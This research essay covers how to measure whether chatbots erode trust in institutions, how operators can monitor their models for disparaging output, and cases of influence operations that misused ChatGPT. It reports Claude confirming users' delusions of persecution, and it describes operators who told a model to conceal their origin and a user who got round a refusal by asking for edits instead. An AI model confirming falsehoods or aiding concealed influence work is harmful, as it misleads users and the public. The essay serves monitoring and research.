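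In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend using discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false news items, as the main outcome and comparing it between the treatment and control groups. The same method works for news outlets. Suppose people start by rating a reliable outlet at 70 and an unreliable one at 40, and the control group's ratings do not change.

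| | Reliable outlet | Unreliable outlet | Average trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| After conversation A | 68 | 20 | 44 | 48 |
| After conversation B | 50 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Both conversations lower average trust, but only conversation A widens the gap between trust in the reliable outlet and trust in the unreliable one. Conversation B produces indiscriminate distrust. A score based on average trust would count both conversations as harmful, while a score based only on trust in the unreliable outlet would count them as equally good.

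The gap alone doesn't show that conversation B did any damage, so Guay and colleagues also recommend reporting the effects on reliable and unreliable sources separately. They point out that the gap treats trusting a reliable source and distrusting an unreliable one as equally valuable. Since people see far more true news than false, researchers might reasonably give reliable sources more weight, provided they choose the weights in advance.

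The weights can change the result. Suppose nine out of ten reports a person sees come from the reliable outlet. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, conversation A gains 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, for a net gain of only 0.2. Conversation B also gains 2 points but loses 0.9 × 20 = 18, for a net loss of 16.

### The signal-detection version

The gap can also change because people use the scale differently. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) gives an example from Higham's own essay marking. When he moved from Canada to Britain, he lowered his average mark from about 70% to about 62% to match local practice, though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

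Signal detection theory separates how people use a rating scale from how well they can tell two kinds of item apart. Higham and colleagues modelled people who were equally good at telling true news from false but used a seven-point scale differently. The gap between their average ratings of true and false news was 0.997 points for people who used the whole scale, 1.184 for those reluctant to give high ratings, and 2.180 for those who mostly chose 1 or 7. A researcher comparing the first and last groups by this gap would have wrongly concluded that the last was twice as discerning.

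They solve this by comparing how people rank the items. For each possible cut-off, researchers calculate the share of reliable outlets and the share of unreliable outlets rated at or above it. Plotting one share against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen reliable outlet has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unreliable one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means people do no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means they rank every reliable outlet above every unreliable one. In the same model, the area varied by only 0.019 between the three ways of using the scale.

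A different method of analysis has already changed conclusions about Bad News, an online game meant to make players more resistant to false news. *Re-examining the bad news game* uses ROC curves to reanalyse earlier experiments. In all but two cases, the game made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. A chatbot that taught people to distrust everything might similarly seem to improve their judgement if researchers looked only at average ratings.

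The area under the curve stays the same when ratings change but their ranking doesn't. Someone who rates the two outlets at 70 and 40 has an area of 1 before the conversation and after either conversation A or B. Researchers would therefore need perhaps ten outlets of each kind, and they should report both the gap and the area. If the gap widens but the area stays the same, people may simply be using the scale differently. Which news report they choose can help show whether their trust has really changed.

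### Who decides what is reliable

A discernment score depends on someone's list of reliable and unreliable sources. If participants dispute the list, the score partly measures how much they agree with the people who wrote it. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust ratings of news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings. This suggests that the broad ranking is not very controversial there. Some outlets are still hard to classify, such as Al Jazeera, which one think tank classified as state-aligned media alongside Russian propaganda sites.

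The list also needs political balance. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 SD, though they were not measurably worse at telling true news from false. If most unreliable outlets on the list were right-wing, a chatbot that moved people to the left could seem to improve their discernment. Researchers should include reliable and unreliable outlets from both sides, publish the list before the study, and check whether the result holds when they leave out disputed outlets or use another organisation's ratings.

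Public bodies are harder to rate, because no fact-checker publishes scores for tax offices and courts. Researchers could use audits or error rates, but these often come from other public bodies that some participants also distrust. Asking about specific statements may be easier. For example, participants could say how much they trust two official forecasts, one that turned out to be right and one that was badly wrong.

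### Trust that people bring with them

People's trust in institutions can affect which chatbot they trust. In early 2025, Huang and colleagues surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on a five-point scale for cognitive trust (confidence in a system's competence) and affective trust (which includes willingness to share feelings with it).

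| Trust in government | Affective trust: DeepSeek / ChatGPT | Cognitive trust: DeepSeek / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.20 / 3.11 | 3.36 / 3.38 |
| High | 3.68 / 3.25 | 3.81 / 3.62 |

DeepSeek's advantage was largest among people who trusted the government, and it almost disappeared among those who did not. The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show that trust in government caused trust in DeepSeek. Its questions about government were mostly about AI policy, so some link with trust in a domestic AI model was likely. The sample also included many young students.

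Still, the result is a reason not to compare the users of different chatbots. If DeepSeek's users in China trusted their government more than ChatGPT's users did, that could be because people who already trusted the government preferred DeepSeek. Earlier trust in institutions would then be a confounder, something that affects both the choice of chatbot and the outcome. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning the chatbot. They should also hide its name or vary it at random, because knowing that a model is foreign may change how people react to its criticism of their government.

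The effect of AI persuasion can vary from person to person, even when participants are randomly assigned. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to move. A model tested in a country with high trust in AI could therefore look more dangerous than the same model tested elsewhere. *Just the Facts* handled a similar problem by comparing treatment and control groups only within each experiment before combining the results. A test in several countries should make the same comparison within each country, and report separate results for people who began with low and high trust in their institutions.

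### Consent and debriefing

Participants in this test would hear one-sided and possibly false claims about institutions they rely on, and they should know this before they agree to take part. Velez and colleagues told their participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and Costello and colleagues told theirs that information in the study might be inaccurate.

Such warnings can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped protect participants who were randomly assigned to read it before talking to a persuasive AI. A consent form may have a similar effect. Researchers can't ethically leave the information out, but they can give every group the same text and publish it. The test would still probably understate the effect on users who have had no warning.

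After the conversation, researchers have to correct what the chatbot said. They could use a second chatbot, as in the conspiracy experiments, and give it the whole conversation, including the hidden instructions, so it can rebut each false claim.

Correcting claims about a real broadcaster takes more care, because some of the criticism may be accurate. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments pushed belief below where it had started. An equally strong correction about a broadcaster, or one that praised it, could leave people trusting it more than it deserves. Researchers should correct only the false or misleading claims and then measure trust again. They should do the same for the trust group, which also heard only one side.

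Debriefing conflicts with the follow-up survey, because researchers who correct the claims immediately cannot learn how long the original effect would have lasted. But if they wait a month, participants may spend that time believing something false about their election authority or ignoring a broadcaster's warnings.

One compromise is to let the chatbot make false claims only in a version of the test where participants are debriefed immediately. In the month-long version, the chatbot would use only accurate criticism with enough context to be fair, and the researchers would avoid the weeks before an election. They would then learn how long any effect of accurate criticism lasts, but not how long any effect of false claims does.

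### Simulated participants

Researchers cannot yet measure a trust shift by testing chatbots on AI models that play the part of users, because the models do not respond enough like real people. Such tests would avoid these ethical problems and be far cheaper than recruiting 11,000 people.

Moore and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated participant, one of which was an ordinary language model told to play a person. To check whether it responded sensibly, they used a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The simulated participant changed its answers more in response to this repetition than to arguments from GPT-5. The repeating persuader ranked second out of six, and the other five were leading AI models.

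Another simulated participant was much easier to persuade in one direction. On whether people convicted of serious crimes should regain the right to vote, it moved almost the whole length of the scale when the persuader argued in favour, but did not move at all when it started at the opposite end and the persuader argued against. If a simulated citizen were this much easier to move towards distrust than trust, almost any chatbot would look dangerous.

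The third kind worked better. It kept a map of related beliefs and updated them step by step using probabilities. An AI judge rated its behaviour about as human-like as real participants' behaviour (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with 65 for the ordinary model. With this kind of participant, the persuader that only repeated itself came last. However, this kind of participant was only slightly better than the others at predicting real people's final beliefs. Moore and colleagues also did not try to model personal trust or threats to identity, which could both easily affect how people respond to criticism of their own country's institutions.

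Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a test. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use them to check that the chatbot follows its instructions, does not name institutions in the issue-only group, and makes about as many remarks in the trust group as in the distrust group.

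## How operators could detect the pattern in use

Unlike outside researchers, operators can see what their models write to millions of people. They can use their logs to tell whether a chatbot has started to disparage governments or news media, and often why, but not whether anyone's trust changed. No operator seems to have published a count of such remarks, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring methods that could help produce one. Both also publish reports on influence operations they have shut down.

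### Three causes and the traces they leave

Suppose an operator learns that its chatbot has been telling people that the national broadcaster lies. One possible cause is a new version of the model that is more cynical than the last, or quicker to agree with cynical users. In that case, the remarks would begin when the new version came out and would appear in conversations with many unconnected people.

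A customer may also have asked for the remarks. Many companies build their own chatbots on an operator's model and give the model standing instructions that users never see. If such an instruction were behind the remarks, they would come from a single customer's service, and the operator could look for the instruction there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such chatbot, which romance scammers had instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. Instructions about a broadcaster are harder to judge, because a group that campaigns against public broadcasting may reasonably run a chatbot that argues its case, as long as users know whose chatbot it is.

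An influence operation leaves different traces, because the people prompting the model are not the people whose trust may fall. They ask the model for posts, articles or translations and publish them elsewhere. A handful of accounts can do this without changing the model's overall behaviour, so a comparison of model versions would miss them. The evidence is in where the accounts connect from, what languages they use and what else they ask for.

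### Counting what the model says

An operator checking whether a model has drifted first has to find the conversations in which its replies mention an institution. A second language model would probably find them more accurately than a keyword search, which would miss indirect references such as "the licence-fee people" for the BBC and match "court" in replies about tennis.

The second model then classifies each reply's stance towards the institution as favourable, neutral or critical. It should judge only what the chatbot wrote, because people often complain about institutions such as tax offices, and counting their complaints would measure public opinion rather than the chatbot's stance.

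Operators should also check whether critical replies make specific or blanket claims. "The broadcaster said the rate would triple and corrected this two days later" describes one event that anyone can look up. "The broadcaster always lies about tax" is a blanket claim that no correction could answer, and a rise in such claims is the clearest warning sign. Specific, sourced criticism can still mislead if it is one-sided, as GPT-4o's mostly accurate arguments for conspiracy theories did. Operators should read a sample of the specific criticisms together to see whether they give a fair picture of the institution.

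Who raised the subject also matters. A chatbot that agrees when a user calls the broadcaster corrupt is probably too inclined to agree with users, whereas one that makes the same accusation when asked only about tax rates has introduced it unprompted. These faults need different training to correct, and a single combined rate wouldn't show which had become more common.

Finally, the operator compares rates between model versions, countries and languages. It should calculate them per conversation that mentions the institution, since a scandal can double the mentions in a week. A scandal can also make every version more critical for good reason, so the operator should compare versions over the same days. Comparing languages would show whether a model is harsher or more flattering in one of them, as audits of default answers have found. But classifiers may make more mistakes in some languages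 than in others, which would look like a difference in the model.

### What Anthropic's monitoring has found

Anthropic already has a tool for part of this work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises large numbers of conversations so that staff do not have to read them. A model describes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

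Clio identified the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics at 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is weak evidence of how well a similar tool would classify stance, because recognising that a conversation is about taxes is much easier than deciding whether a remark about a broadcaster is fair.

To protect privacy, Clio's model leaves private details out of each conversation's summary and each group's description. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group that still reveals something private. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

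Some of these protections would hinder monitoring of trust. Tamkin and colleagues warn that they may hide discussions of some public figures and organisations, so a count of remarks about a particular broadcaster might miss some. Clio also does not support analysis by geography. An operator could instead record which country's institutions a reply mentions, without knowing where the user is. The published analyses also leave out business customers, so they would not reveal a chatbot that a customer had configured to attack the press.

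When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, can trace results to individual accounts, and also cover some of the traffic from customers' own software. In the months before the 2024 American elections, they had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, ran Clio on them and reviewed the resulting groups. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

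Anthropic has used Clio to find mistakes in its other classifiers. It compared how often a classifier flagged each group of conversations with how concerning another model rated the group. The two measures mostly agreed (r = 0.71), but the disagreements showed that the classifiers had been wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Operators could use the same comparison to check whether a stance classifier was wrongly flagging students' essays on media bias.

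*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest any operator has come to counting damaging remarks about institutions. It studied how AI conversations can leave people with false beliefs or with decisions that are not really their own, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. One scale measured the potential to distort a user's view of reality. A severe rating meant that the AI had confirmed delusional beliefs, for example about a government plot, or had made up information.

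Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. In one group of severe cases, the AI repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues, government agencies or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Most often, users sought this confirmation and built on it as the conversation went on. The AI distorted reality more often by agreeing with people than by inventing facts.

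These cases are far more extreme than a remark that the broadcaster always lies, which would probably count as moderate at most. But they suggest that much of the disparagement an operator finds will come from models agreeing with suspicious users. A test with only neutral questions would miss it.

The ratings were fairly coarse. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating of "mild" would meet that standard whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, but it deliberately removed those in which users showed malicious intent, so the study would have missed many influence operations.

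Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They do not attribute the increase to the models, because the kinds of people who submitted ratings may also have changed. An operator that only plotted disparaging remarks over time would face the same uncertainty.

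### Fixed questions and randomised surveys

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending the same questions to the old and new models before each release. Most should be ordinary questions, such as what a tax on second homes will cost, and should cover several countries and languages. Some should come from users who are already suspicious. Others should be about institutions that have failed, so that a model trained to praise every public body would do badly.

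The operator needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of answers containing a blanket accusation. The answers should come from many questions, because a hundred answers to one question mostly show how the model handles that question.

Companies already compare models' political bias in this way. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also covers measuring political bias ahead of elections. However, a model could get an excellent score for even-handedness and still be unfair to institutions, for example if it was equally scornful of courts and newspapers whichever party they annoyed.

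To find out whether its users' trust changed, an operator has to run a randomised test. It could invite users to join a study, give half of the volunteers the new version and half the old one for a month, and survey both groups before and after. It would need about 2,260 people per group to detect a shift of 0.05 SD, which is a small number for a service with millions of users.

A comparison between two versions would find no difference if both lowered trust equally. The study therefore also needs a group that uses no chatbot for the month, or one whose chatbot avoids commenting on institutions. Volunteers may also differ from typical users. Since the operator would prefer to find no effect, it should publish its plan before collecting data.

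Users' ratings of answers can't replace a survey. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the study had rated moderately or severely distorting.

### What exposed influence operations

The best-documented recent cases come from October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at foreign news sites. Members of the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and these reports were especially revealing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. A classifier that looked for hostile remarks about governments would therefore have found little.

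The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), this led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably ran the institute, and that its Latin American staff apparently did not know this. The group also wrote most of its prompts in Russian and, because OpenAI blocks access from Russia, used VPNs to hide its location. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill says the group was caught partly because it tried to save itself work.

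Parts of the campaign could clearly have damaged trust in public bodies. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Another trick relied on schools' trust in a regional education authority in Peru. The operators said they had sent the schools a fake email from the authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist.

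OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, its highest rating so far. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, such as from one social media platform to several or into the news. It does not measure whether Bolivians came to trust their water company or government less, and nobody seems to have asked them. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' reports are poor evidence of success.

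The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for more than a year before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts.

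An earlier case shows why operators can't rely on the content of the writing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. Many of the comments complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and the accounts that posted them linked to genuine news stories. A real American with a high bill could have written them. OpenAI says such themes can nudge people "toward distrust of US institutions", but it put this activity in the lowest impact category because hardly anyone engaged with it. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who criticise them.

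Even a minor use of AI can lead investigators to a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts promoting a body called the International Burke Institute. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found 34 were copied from elsewhere. One of the operators had also used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel, attacking the German government and the EU. The group had told the model to hide any sign that the writers were Russian.

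No single operator sees every part of a campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described the group using Chinese models on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor them.

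Sharing information between companies helps operators detect the pattern. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that information from Anthropic allowed it to connect one influence operation to an actor it had already banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from the previous eight months, nine of which were influence operations, according to the broadcaster WDBO. Anthropic said it might see such an operation while people were still building it, whereas social media companies can act only once the posts are circulating.

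All these reports describe groups that got caught. A group that wrote its internal reports by hand and used AI only to polish a few articles would be much harder to find, so careless groups are probably over-represented.

### Why most flags would be false

When an operator searches a huge number of conversations for something rare, most of the conversations it flags will be false positives. Suppose it has 10 million conversations, and in 1,000 of them the chatbot makes an unprovoked blanket accusation against an institution. The operator's classifier flags 95% of those 1,000 (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the rest (its specificity).

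| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 100,940 flagged conversations (0.94%) are real cases. At five minutes each, reviewing every flagged conversation would take about 8,400 hours, with more than 99% of that time spent reading innocent people's conversations.

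Searching only conversations about politics, public policy or social issues would greatly reduce false flags. At the 5.75% share that Anthropic found, these would make up about 575,000 of the 10 million conversations. If all 1,000 real cases are among them, the same classifier produces 5,740 false flags instead of 99,990, and about 14% of its flags are real. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a classifier is most likely to misclassify conversations about politics.

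Looking for repeated flags on the same account also helps. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, a user with 100 of them would get one false flag on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in ten million. But they are often not independent. For example, someone who writes about the failings of the national broadcaster for a living could set off the classifier every day for the same reason.

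An operator that only wants to know how common the problem is does not need to identify the real cases. It can use a correction that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Here the flagged rate is 1.0094%, so the true rate is (0.010094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.01%, which matches the correct figure of 1,000 cases in 10 million.

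The correction works only if the operator knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the operator assumes a rate of 0.9% when the actual rate is 1%, the formula gives about 11,600 cases, nearly twelve times too many. If it assumes 1.1%, the formula gives about minus 9,600. To estimate the true rate of the pattern to within half its value, the operator would need people to label roughly 17 million harmless conversations, which is more than it has.

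Checking a random sample of the flagged conversations works much better. In a sample of 2,000, reviewers would expect to find about 19 real cases. Scaling that up and allowing for the 5% of cases that the classifier misses gives an estimate of about 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 1,600. The operator still has to know what share of real cases the classifier catches, which is difficult when real cases are so rare.

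Comparisons between versions are also more reliable than absolute rates, because the false positives largely cancel out. Suppose the true rate is 0.01% with the old model and 0.1% with the new one. The flagged rate rises from 1.009% to 1.094%, a difference far too large to be chance with 10 million conversations for each version. Dividing the difference by 0.94 gives the true increase of 0.09 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often with both models, which may be false if the new one writes longer answers or uses more irony. Reviewers should check a sample from each version.

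The same arithmetic applies to published figures, such as the 0.076% rate of severe distortion in Claude conversations. That rate is meaningful only if the whole process wrongly labels far fewer than 0.076% of harmless conversations as severe.

### The danger of watching for distrust

A system that detects hostility to institutions could easily become a way to find critics. A whistleblower who asks a chatbot to help draft a complaint about the tax office, or a journalist who uses one to investigate a public broadcaster, will discuss the institution's misconduct at length. The system could flag either of them dozens of times in a week.

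Account-level signs are no safer on their own. The people behind the Iranian campaign wrote in Persian, used VPNs, asked for polished English and published under invented names. A dissident in Tehran who writes for foreign websites might do all of those things for her own safety. She differs from a covert campaign in who directs the work and whether one group runs many identities. In OpenAI's cases, the best evidence on those points came from sources such as internal reports. An operator that banned accounts based on language, VPN use and subject would silence people like her.

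Governments already use AI to look for critics. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the Chinese government used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In the June case, OpenAI found a user asking ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no help with collecting it. An operator that scored its own users' hostility to the government would be doing much of the work of identifying critics, and a court or security service could then demand the scores.

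The safest protection is not to create records that combine a person's identity with their attitude to the government, and operators don't need them. An operator can check whether a model has drifted without knowing who the user was, as long as it knows what the model wrote and which version wrote it. To investigate a customer's chatbot, it needs the customer's name and instructions, but not the opinions of the chatbot's users. To find an influence operation, it has to look at accounts, but it can start from signs of coordination and deception instead of political views.

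Summaries can also put people at risk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. A group titled "complaints about corruption at the port authority" could endanger its members without naming them if only a few people work there.

Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based only on Clio's groups, and it lets only a small number of staff see results that it can trace to accounts. Other operators should adopt at least those rules. They should also let people appeal, since even a careful reviewer may mistake a person campaigning for a cause for part of an influence campaign. Publishing the number of government requests for such data would let outsiders see whether monitoring was turning into surveillance.

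### Warning users

An operator that finds through monitoring that its model is disparaging institutions can retrain the model or restore the old version. It can act against a customer who instructed the model to do this and hid the instruction from users. It can also ban an influence operation's accounts and alert the platforms that carry its posts. Users may also be talking to another company's slanted chatbot, and researchers have tested whether warning them helps.

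*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some of them read a short text before talking to a model that was trying to change their political views. The text explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Without this warning, views moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The warning reduced that movement by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%).

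Some participants also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no measurable difference. So operators can give a general warning without knowing who configured a chatbot or why. The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI either.

A warning that the chatbot is politically biased is a worse choice because it can lead people to reject accurate information. The warning in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive when it truthfully corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning, which showed the head of OpenAI with a politician from the other party. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

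The general warning might have the same drawback, because the experiments tested it only on models that were arguing for one side. Ideally, it would make people doubt an unsupported claim that the broadcaster always lies but leave them still willing to believe an accurate account of its mistakes. Neither experiment measured trust in institutions or followed people who saw the same notice every day and might soon stop reading it. An operator could test both effects by showing the warning to a random half of the volunteers in its survey.
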